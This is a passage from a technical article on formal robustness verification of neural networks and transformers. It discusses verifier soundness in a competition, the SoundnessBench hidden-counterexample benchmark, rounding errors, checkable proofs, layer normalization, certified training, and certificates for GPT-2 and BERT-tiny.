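ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere, three on ACAS Xu and seven on the distribution-shift benchmark. A penalty can mean either a false proof or an invalid counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues do not separate the two. On ACAS Xu, the leading tools agree that 47 properties are false, and ACT found valid counterexamples to 46 of them. At least two of its three penalties there must therefore be for invalid counterexamples to true properties. On the distribution-shift benchmark, other tools disproved all seven penalized properties, so some or all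 of those penalties could be for false proofs.

ACT checks itself for unsoundness by running the network on sampled inputs and testing whether the values inside the network lie within the computed bounds. A value outside its bounds proves that something is wrong, but passing the check is only weak evidence of soundness, because random inputs rarely produce values near the extremes.

Suppose a value inside the network is the sum of all 3,072 pixel changes, each chosen at random between −ε and ε. The value can be as large as 3,072ε, but its standard deviation is only 32ε. If a faulty verifier computed a range only a tenth as wide as the true one, random samples would practically never fall outside it. An attack that pushed every pixel in the same direction would expose the error. Zhang and Sui do not say in their entry how ACT chooses its samples.

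The competition neither confirmed nor refuted ACT's result. α,β-CROWN supports the verdict for 123 images, but most of the other 77 verdicts rest on ACT's report alone. Those images also survived a strong attack, so many of them may well be robust, but surviving an attack doesn't show that ACT's proofs are valid.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

One way to test a verifier is to give it properties that are known to be false but whose counterexamples are hard for adversarial attacks to find. Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench for this purpose, citing Marabou's 2023 result as an example of why such tests are needed. The benchmark contains 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 small networks.

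For each network, the researchers generated 20 random inputs with random labels. For ten of these inputs, they chose a counterexample by changing every input value by 98 to 100 per cent of ε. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals: misclassifying the ten counterexamples and resisting attacks everywhere else.

Zhou and colleagues stopped rewarding the wrong class's lead at the chosen points once it reached 0.01. Ordinary training would keep increasing that lead, which would make the points easier for an attack to find. They also trained against the attack's perturbations from the last 300 rounds, because training on only the newest ones tended to undo the resistance to earlier ones. In tests on small convolutional networks, using only the newest perturbations produced no hidden counterexamples.

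Finally, they discarded every planted counterexample that strong attacks could find. They used AutoAttack, a package of attacks, and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, 50 times as many steps as in the filter for vit_2023.

Two of the networks are vision transformers that classify images of 5 × 5 pixels, one with a single colour channel and the other with three. Each pixel is its own patch, so attention works over at least 25 tokens. Both networks have two heads and an embedding width of 16, and ε is 0.2 on inputs between −1 and 1. Each network has ten counterexamples, and the attacks found none of them. In the three-channel network, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.0007 away from the counterexample, less than half a per cent of ε.

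The next table shows three verifiers' results on these two networks, with 100 seconds per instance. The ordinary instances have no planted counterexample, but their true answers are unknown.

| Verifier | False proofs (of 20) | Hidden counterexamples found (of 20) | Ordinary instances reported as proved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 19 | 0 | 20 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 0 | 0 |

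Marabou's 19 false proofs confirm that its 2023 version was unsound on softmax attention. The other two rows are weak evidence of soundness, since a program that always ran out of time would get the same result. Zhou and colleagues also tested PyRAT, but the version they used did not support these transformers, and neither did Marabou's 2024 version. They did not test ACT, Vibecheck or n2v.

SoundnessBench exposed an error in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on other networks. Both tools reported proofs of all ten properties with hidden counterexamples on two convolutional networks with average pooling. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its mean. The error came from auto_LiRPA, the library both tools used to compute bounds. Its code treated the window as always moving by its own width, which was not true of these networks. The developers have since fixed it.

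Two verifiers that share code can agree because they share an error. If NeuralSAT still uses auto_LiRPA, as α,β-CROWN does, their agreement on the competition's vision transformers is weak evidence that the library's softmax bounds are correct. If Vibecheck computes bounds with its own code, its proofs for most of the same images are better evidence.

A verifier can also pass tests despite having a serious bug. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input region and all intermediate bounds towards the values at the original input. On four small convolutional networks, they had to shrink the ranges by 26 to 50 per cent before either tool made its first false claim. In a separate test, they had to discard 38 to 45 per cent of the new subproblems in each round of branch-and-bound before a false claim appeared.

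This is probably because the correct bounds were so loose that even much narrower ones proved nothing. The tools proved nothing on the vision transformers, so an error there might have to be even larger to show up.

The competition has included versions of SoundnessBench, but none with attention. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 version as a simple feedforward ReLU network in which every property was false. The 2026 version added a residual network and some properties that hold. α,β-CROWN received one penalty on it and NeuralSAT eight. ACT did not enter. The organizers apparently did not score tools against the benchmark's known answers, since Ladner and colleagues list that as an idea for future competitions.

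Penalties on the other benchmarks also give some idea of a tool's reliability. In 2026, PyRAT, Vibecheck and n2v received none, α,β-CROWN received only the one on SoundnessBench, and NeuralSAT received 94. These counts are a crude measure of false proofs because they also include penalties for invalid counterexamples. A new tool called Agate received the most, 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

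### Rounding errors

A verifier with no bugs of this kind can still be wrong because of rounding. The bounds on softmax and products are proved for real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, each rounding changes a number by up to about 6 parts in 100 million. A weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values can be off by up to about 0.0002 times the sum of the absolute values of its terms, although the error is usually far smaller. In 64-bit arithmetic, the factor of 0.0002 falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹³. α,β-CROWN can use either precision.

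The exponential magnifies rounding errors because an absolute error in a score becomes a relative error in its exponential. Storing a score near 50 as a 32-bit number can change it by 0.0000019. Its exponential then changes by 1.9 parts in a million, about 32 times the relative error that a single rounding can cause.

Rounding in addition and division can also put a bound on the wrong side of the true value. Suppose a token's score is 20 higher than the only other score. Its weight is 1/(1 + exp(−20)), or about 0.999999998. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + exp(−20) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed lower bound is 1, which is above the true weight. This tiny error matters only if the final margin is also tiny.

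Overflow is more dangerous. The exponential of 89 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores it as infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives "not a number". Any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false. A program that reports a proof unless it finds a bound at or below zero would then report a proof that does not exist. Writing softmax with score differences does not fully prevent this, because loose ranges can allow large positive differences.

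Outward rounding keeps bounds valid despite rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This is straightforward for division, because the IEEE 754 floating-point standard requires correct rounding in the chosen direction, but the standard only recommends correct rounding for the exponential. A verifier therefore needs a proved error limit for its exponential routine and has to widen the resulting bounds by that amount.

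PyRAT's developers state that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not guarantee this for graphics cards. PyRAT switched to a graphics card in 2026, so the guarantee may not cover its latest proofs. The other teams with proofs on vit_2023 do not claim floating-point soundness in their 2026 entries.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples with inputs slightly outside the allowed region. If a property held within the region but failed just outside it, opposite answers could both be correct. The 2026 rule removed the tolerance for inputs but not for outputs, so opposite answers can still both score points.

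If one tool reports a proof and another submits an input at which the correct class still leads by 0.00003, both can get points. A tool that reports a false proof also avoids a penalty if the only known counterexamples are this close to the boundary.

The organizers run every counterexample in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing networks. This makes the verdict reproducible, but ONNX Runtime rounds too. Ladner and colleagues point out that a borderline counterexample may be valid when one program executes the network and invalid when another does. Rounding also limits proofs about exact arithmetic, which do not strictly cover the rounded computation that a user runs.

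### Proofs that another program can check

Testing can show that a verifier is unsound, but it cannot show that a particular proof is correct. Showing that would require the verifier to write its proof to a file that a small, separate program can check.

For a ReLU network, a proof file can contain the tree of splits and, for each final piece, a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. The checker confirms that the pieces cover the whole region and repeats the arithmetic exactly, using fractions. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the splits or the multipliers.

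Softmax attention would require some additional checks. The McCormick planes are easy, because they follow from multiplying two non-negative differences, and a checker can do that exactly. The reciprocal of a fraction is also a fraction. The exponential of a fraction other than zero is never a fraction, so the checker has to work with bounds on it. For a tangent at c, any fraction E between 0 and exp(c) is enough:

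exp(s) ≥ E · (1 + s − c)

If 1 + s − c is negative, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the inequality holds. Otherwise, the right-hand side is no larger than the true tangent, which never rises above the exponential. For an upper bound, the checker can use a chord whose endpoints are fractions slightly above the true exponentials.

A power series provides these fractions. The first five terms for exp(1) are 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 = 65/24, or about 2.7083. The remaining terms add less than 1/100, so exp(1) lies between 2.7083 and 2.7184. More terms would narrow the range. LeanCert's verified interval bounds cover softmax, so part of such a checker already exists.

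Checking these proofs does not require a solution to Tarski's problem about the exponential, because a checker only has to confirm particular inequalities that the verifier has already found.

The main difficulty would be the size of the file. The larger vision transformer in vit_2023 has 2,304 softmax weights per image. If branch-and-bound finished with 1,000 pieces and each piece had its own ranges, the file would need bounds for about 2.3 million exponentials and a much larger number of products.

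Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods for producing proofs each work only with a particular verifier, so they cannot test most other tools. NeuralSAT's developers, among others, are working on this problem. The competition does not yet require proof files, although Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal. The vision-transformer proofs from 2026 therefore still depend on the correctness of each tool's own code.

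## How far are the verified networks from ordinary transformers?

Even a fully checked proof covers only the network the verifier analysed. The networks certified so far keep the ordinary softmax, but their designers often changed the normalization, trained them to be easier to verify, or made them very small.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Ordinary transformers use layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector before or after every attention and feed-forward step. For a vector with d entries and mean μ, it computes

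y_k = γ_k · (x_k − μ)/σ + β_k, where σ² = average of (x_j − μ)² + 0.00001

and γ and β are learned constants. Subtracting the mean is linear. The division is not, because σ depends on the same entries as the numerator.

For any t between 1 and 3, the vector (t, −t) has mean 0 and standard deviation t, so layer normalization always maps it to (1, −1), apart from the effect of the small stabilizing constant. A verifier that bounds the numerator and the standard deviation separately gets a range of 1 to 3 for each, so it can only place the first entry between 0.33 and 3. Linear bounds can preserve some of the cancellation between the two, but the squares, the square root, the reciprocal and the final product each add error.

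In the 16-token sentiment classifier of width 256, one normalization step contains 4,096 squares and 4,096 products, far fewer than the 131,072 products in attention. But all 256 entries of a token are divided by the same standard deviation σ, so a loose bound on σ loosens the bounds on all of them. The worst case occurs when the range of every deviation x_j − μ includes zero. The interval lower bound on the variance is then zero, leaving only the constant 0.00001 under the square root, so the verifier must allow for division by σ multiplying each deviation by up to 316.

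Layer normalization limits the size of its output. Before scaling by γ and shifting by β, the d entries sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d. If one entry is z, the other d − 1 entries sum to −z, so their squares sum to at least z²/(d − 1). Therefore z² + z²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which gives z² ≤ d − 1.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this limit on a two-layer transformer of width 8, using polynomial zonotopes. Without the limit, the average output range was 1.10 wide at ε = 0.01 and 4,481 wide at ε = 0.1. Adding the limit reduced the range at ε = 0.1 to 8.3 and left the range at ε = 0.01 unchanged. Because the limit is the same for every input, it stops bounds from becoming extremely wide but doesn't tighten bounds that are already reasonable. At width 768, it allows entries of up to 27.7, although a typical entry has a magnitude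 of about 1.

Removing the division avoids the problem. Shi and colleagues removed it from their 2020 sentiment classifiers and found that accuracy stayed comparable. The competition's vision transformers avoid the problem by using batch normalization. The four vision transformers that Shi and colleagues used to test GenBaB probably kept a division that depends on the input, because they contained squares and square roots that GenBaB could split, and batch normalization involves neither.

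These changes seem easy to make in a small network trained from scratch, but they are much less convenient for an existing model. Removing the division from a trained GPT-2, for example, would alter the output of every layer, so the model would need further training.

### Training a network to be verifiable

PGD training perturbs each batch of training images to try to make the current network misclassify them, then trains the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. This makes the network more robust, but it doesn't directly reward tight bounds as a loss based on interval bound propagation (IBP) does.

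*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent leading methods for certified training, which the paper formalizes with a centre μ and a radius r for each interval. A linear layer with weights W and bias b changes them to

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W| r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Consider a neuron with 64 inputs and weights of ±1/8. If each input changes by r in a random direction, the output typically moves by about r, but the interval's radius becomes 8r. A single neuron can actually reach this worst case. But the same input rarely produces the worst case for every neuron at once, so most of the growth over several layers is slack. Ten such layers would multiply the radius by about a billion. An IBP loss encourages the network to use weights for which this growth is smaller.

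Verifiers have certified text encoders and one of the two competition transformers without an added loss of this kind, so *Position* (2025) goes too far in presenting such a loss as a requirement for certificates based on intervals or linear bounds. The claim is fair for useful radii on images, where verification of ordinarily trained networks usually fails at 1/255.

The competition's designers do not report the accuracy of their two vision transformers after ordinary training, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy was lost to robust training and how much to the networks' small size. Ladner and colleagues reproduce figures for convolutional networks that show the trade-off between accuracy and robustness more clearly. Konstantin Kaulen trained these networks on CIFAR-10 with recent certified-training methods and ran α,β-CROWN on the full test set, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

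| Network | ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Training for the larger radius lowers ordinary accuracy by about 27 percentage points. At 2/255, the wider network classifies more images correctly but has lower certified accuracy, partly because the verifier leaves more than twice as many images undecided.

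On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of the better vision transformer cannot exceed 62.21 per cent at any radius, while the narrower convolutional network reaches 66.04 per cent at twice the competition's radius. These transformers therefore offer no advantage to someone who only wants a certified CIFAR-10 classifier, though they are useful as test cases for attention.

Another way to make a network verifiable is to limit its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues against this for language models, partly because the limit prevents attention from switching sharply between tokens. With two tokens, putting a weight of 0.99 on one requires a score difference of 4.6, so moving that weight to the other requires the difference to change by 9.2. A low Lipschitz constant prevents a small change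 in the input from changing the scores that much.

### Tokens, width and depth

The competition's transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, less than a thousandth of the roughly 86 million in ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. ViT-Base has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a width of 768. Each layer has about 12 × 768² weights, a third in attention and the rest in the feed-forward part, so the layers account for about 85 million of the parameters.

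Parameter count alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Verifiers settled nearly all the competition's image-generator instances, in networks of up to 68 million parameters, because only five inputs vary. In an image classifier, every pixel can vary, and the computation required depends heavily on how many values the verifier has to relate to those pixels.

ViT-Base normally reads images of 224 × 224 pixels, with 150,528 colour values, and splits them into 196 patches. The output of each layer also has 196 × 768 = 150,528 values. Linear lower bounds on all these outputs in terms of the colour values have 150,528² coefficients, or about 23 billion. In 32-bit precision they fill 91 gigabytes, and the upper bounds fill another 91. The graphics cards that most teams used in the 2026 competition have 24 gigabytes. For the 16-token sentiment classifier with one perturbed word,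 the same calculation gives 4 megabytes.

Attention scores take up even more space. A layer of ViT-Base has 460,992 of them, and their lower bounds alone would fill 278 gigabytes. The number of scores grows with the square of the number of patches, and the number of pixels grows linearly with the number of patches, so doubling the patches at a fixed patch size multiplies the storage by eight. A verifier can process the values in batches and discard the coefficients after each batch, but it then needs more passes.

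In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) identify memory as the practical limit on bound propagation, because standard programs keep all weights and coefficients on one graphics card. They adapt two techniques for training large models to auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN, so that several cards can share the matrices. This raises the limit on network size but does not by itself tighten the bounds.

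Deeper networks take more computation to verify because every layer needs its own intermediate bounds, and a backward method has to carry each of them back through all the earlier layers. Three layers require 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 layer crossings, and twelve layers require 78. The twelve-layer network has four times as many layers but takes 13 times as much work, even if all the layers are the same size.

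The errors also compound with depth. In the 2020 experiments on Yelp, adding a second layer divided the radius certified by interval arithmetic by about 1,400, and adding a third divided it by another 300. Linear bounds lose much less per layer. The benefit of better bounds can also grow with depth, as it did for the tuned bounds in Huang and colleagues' interval analysis.

Polynomial zonotopes run into the same problem, even though they handle products exactly. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer of width 8 and tested whether the token with the most attention stayed the same at ε = 0.005. When they passed the zonotopes through the network layer by layer, they certified 12.5 per cent of the cases in the third layer and none in the fourth. Their attacks failed to change the top token in 95 per cent of the cases in the third layer and 80 per cent in the fourth.

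Lipschitz constants worsen even faster, because the constants of successive layers multiply. For the first three layers of the same network, Zhang and colleagues computed constants of 20.3, 9.4 and 11.6, whose product is about 2,200. For twelve layers with a constant of 10 each, the product would be a trillion.

Width has a similar effect. At ε = 0.01, the width of the output range averaged 2.0 for a transformer of width 8 and 233 for one of width 128, which has 265,000 parameters. Zhang and colleagues call the second result meaningful because interval arithmetic gives 1,142. But the range is still between 233 and 235 wide when ε is ten times larger. Since the bound barely changes with ε, it has probably reached the general limit on layer normalization and contains little information about the particular input.

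### GPT-2 and BERT-tiny

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to two pretrained models, BERT-tiny and the smallest GPT-2, with layer normalization intact. BERT-tiny has two layers, a width of 128 and 4.4 million parameters, but about 3.9 million of these are word embeddings, which the network looks up before the perturbation begins. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 124 million parameters.

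The perturbations change all token embeddings at once, by up to ε in every coordinate. For BERT-tiny, the predicted sentiment of an eight-token text must stay the same. For GPT-2, the most likely next token out of all 50,257 in the vocabulary must stay the same. The next table shows the results for 100 BERT-tiny inputs and 50 GPT-2 inputs.

| Model | ε | Reported as certified | Not broken by attack |
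|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.0005 | 98% | 99% |
| BERT-tiny | 0.001 | 97% | 98% |
| BERT-tiny | 0.002 | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-2 | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Certifying one input took 0.7 seconds for BERT-tiny and about 22 seconds for GPT-2. The certificates are not proofs. If they were, these would be by far the largest softmax transformers with a certified output.

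The method avoids the build-up of errors by replacing the whole network with a linear function around the original input x₀:

f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + Jδ + R

Here J is the matrix of derivatives at x₀, and R is the error of the linear approximation. A proof needs an upper limit on R that holds everywhere in the region. One such limit is ε times the largest change in the derivatives, but finding that change is itself a hard verification problem. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the change at 30 sampled points, take the maximum, add a correction for curvature and multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 for BERT-tiny or 2 for GPT-2.

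The largest change among 30 points can be much smaller than the largest change in the region, and no fixed safety factor is guaranteed to cover the difference. The GPT-2 analysis computes derivatives for only the 20 most likely tokens and limits the scores of all the others with a second estimate, based on 20 samples.

Zhang and colleagues maintain that the results are sound because the sampled estimate of R is never more than 1.33 per cent of a proven limit on R. This does not establish soundness, because the true error is also below the proven limit, and an estimate far below that limit can easily be too small. The proven limit is too loose to help. In the four-layer test network at ε = 0.005, it reaches 125 after three layers, while the average margin on BERT-tiny is about 1.5.

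The estimate failed on two GPT-2 inputs, which the method certified with a safety factor of 1.5 before an attack changed the predicted token. Zhang and colleagues then raised the factor to 2, which eliminated both failures but lowered the share certified at ε = 0.002 from 54 to 40 per cent. They found no further counterexamples among 450 combinations of input and radius, but this is weak evidence that the new factor is large enough because they had chosen it using some of the same cases.

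One of their tables contains another contradiction. For the fourth layer of the small test network at ε = 0.005, they report certifying that the most-attended token cannot change in 34 of 40 cases (85 per cent), but their attacks left it unchanged in only 32 (80 per cent). Unless one of the figures is a misprint, at least two of the certificates are false.

The results for the first attention layer have a firmer basis. If no normalization comes between the perturbed embeddings and the scores, as in BERT-tiny, each score is exactly a quadratic function of the perturbation, so the method can bound the difference between two scores term by term, without sampling. GPT-2 normalizes the embeddings first, which adds an error term, but Zhang and colleagues describe that calculation as fully analytical too.

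At ε = 0.001, the most-attended token in GPT-2's first layer is certified to stay the same in 70.2 per cent of cases, close to the 72.7 per cent in which attacks failed to change it. This result applies to a real, unmodified language model, but concerns only a small part of it, since the query and key matrices involved contain about 1.2 million of the 124 million parameters.

Such results can still correct an interpretation of a model. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in this layer, 0.1 and 0.10, that attend to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 prompts. At ε = 0.0005, they proved that the most-attended token stayed the same in all 60 for head 0.10 but in only one for head 0.1.

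Passing the zonotopes through the first layer without sampling certifies nothing in the second layer at ε = 0.001. Zhang and colleagues report 26.9 per cent for interval arithmetic there. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the intervals start from the sampled approximation.

The better evidence for a whole pretrained network comes from a side comparison, which tested α-CROWN on BERT-tiny with its GELU activation replaced by a similar function, x/(1 + exp(−1.702x)), and its softmax rewritten in a form the program could handle. α-CROWN certified nine of ten inputs at ε = 0.0005 and 0.001, and eight at 0.002, in about 11 or 12 seconds each. Its bounds do not rely on sampling, so these results are proofs, provided the program is correct. Replacing the activation lowered accuracy on the test inputs from 100 to 90 per cent.

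TinyBERT, which Liu and colleagues certified for changes to one word, has roughly 4.7 million weights in its four layers, compared with about 0.4 million in BERT-tiny's two. These weights are counted the same way as for ViT-Base.

All these radii are small compared with the distances between tokens. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the change needed to reach the nearest other token, so a proof at this radius would not cover even a single word substitution.

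Since there are far too many texts to check one by one, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes restricting the inputs to sets with a compact description, such as all texts that match a given pattern.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the model instead. Its GPT-2-scale experiment substitutes a short symbolic program for one mechanism that handles quotation marks, then adjusts the rest of the network under constraints. It then verifies several properties of the resulting three-connection circuit, including robustness to continuous changes, on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify unmodified GPT-2.

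### Guarantees from sampling

Randomized smoothing can handle networks as large as ViT-Base because it only needs to run them. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s and the winning class has a probability of at least p > 1/2, the answer cannot change within an ℓ₂ radius of

s · Φ⁻¹(p)

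where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

This theorem is rigorous, but it applies to the new classifier that votes over noisy copies, so the original network may still change its answer within the same radius. Because p is estimated from a finite number of samples, the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 per cent.

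When every pixel can change, the radius also covers only a small change to each one. For an image with 150,528 colour values, an ℓ₂ radius of 0.58 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0015, or about 0.4/255. *Position* makes the related point that smoothing gives the same radius in every direction, while interval and linear bounds depend on how the network responds to each part of the input.

Some competition tools also offer statistical modes. Ladner and colleagues describe one in NNV that uses conformal prediction, which calibrates a range on sampled outputs to contain a new output with a chosen probability. This mode scales to larger networks and inputs than NNV's exact methods do. However, its guarantee allows rare counterexamples outside the range, which a proof of robustness would rule out.
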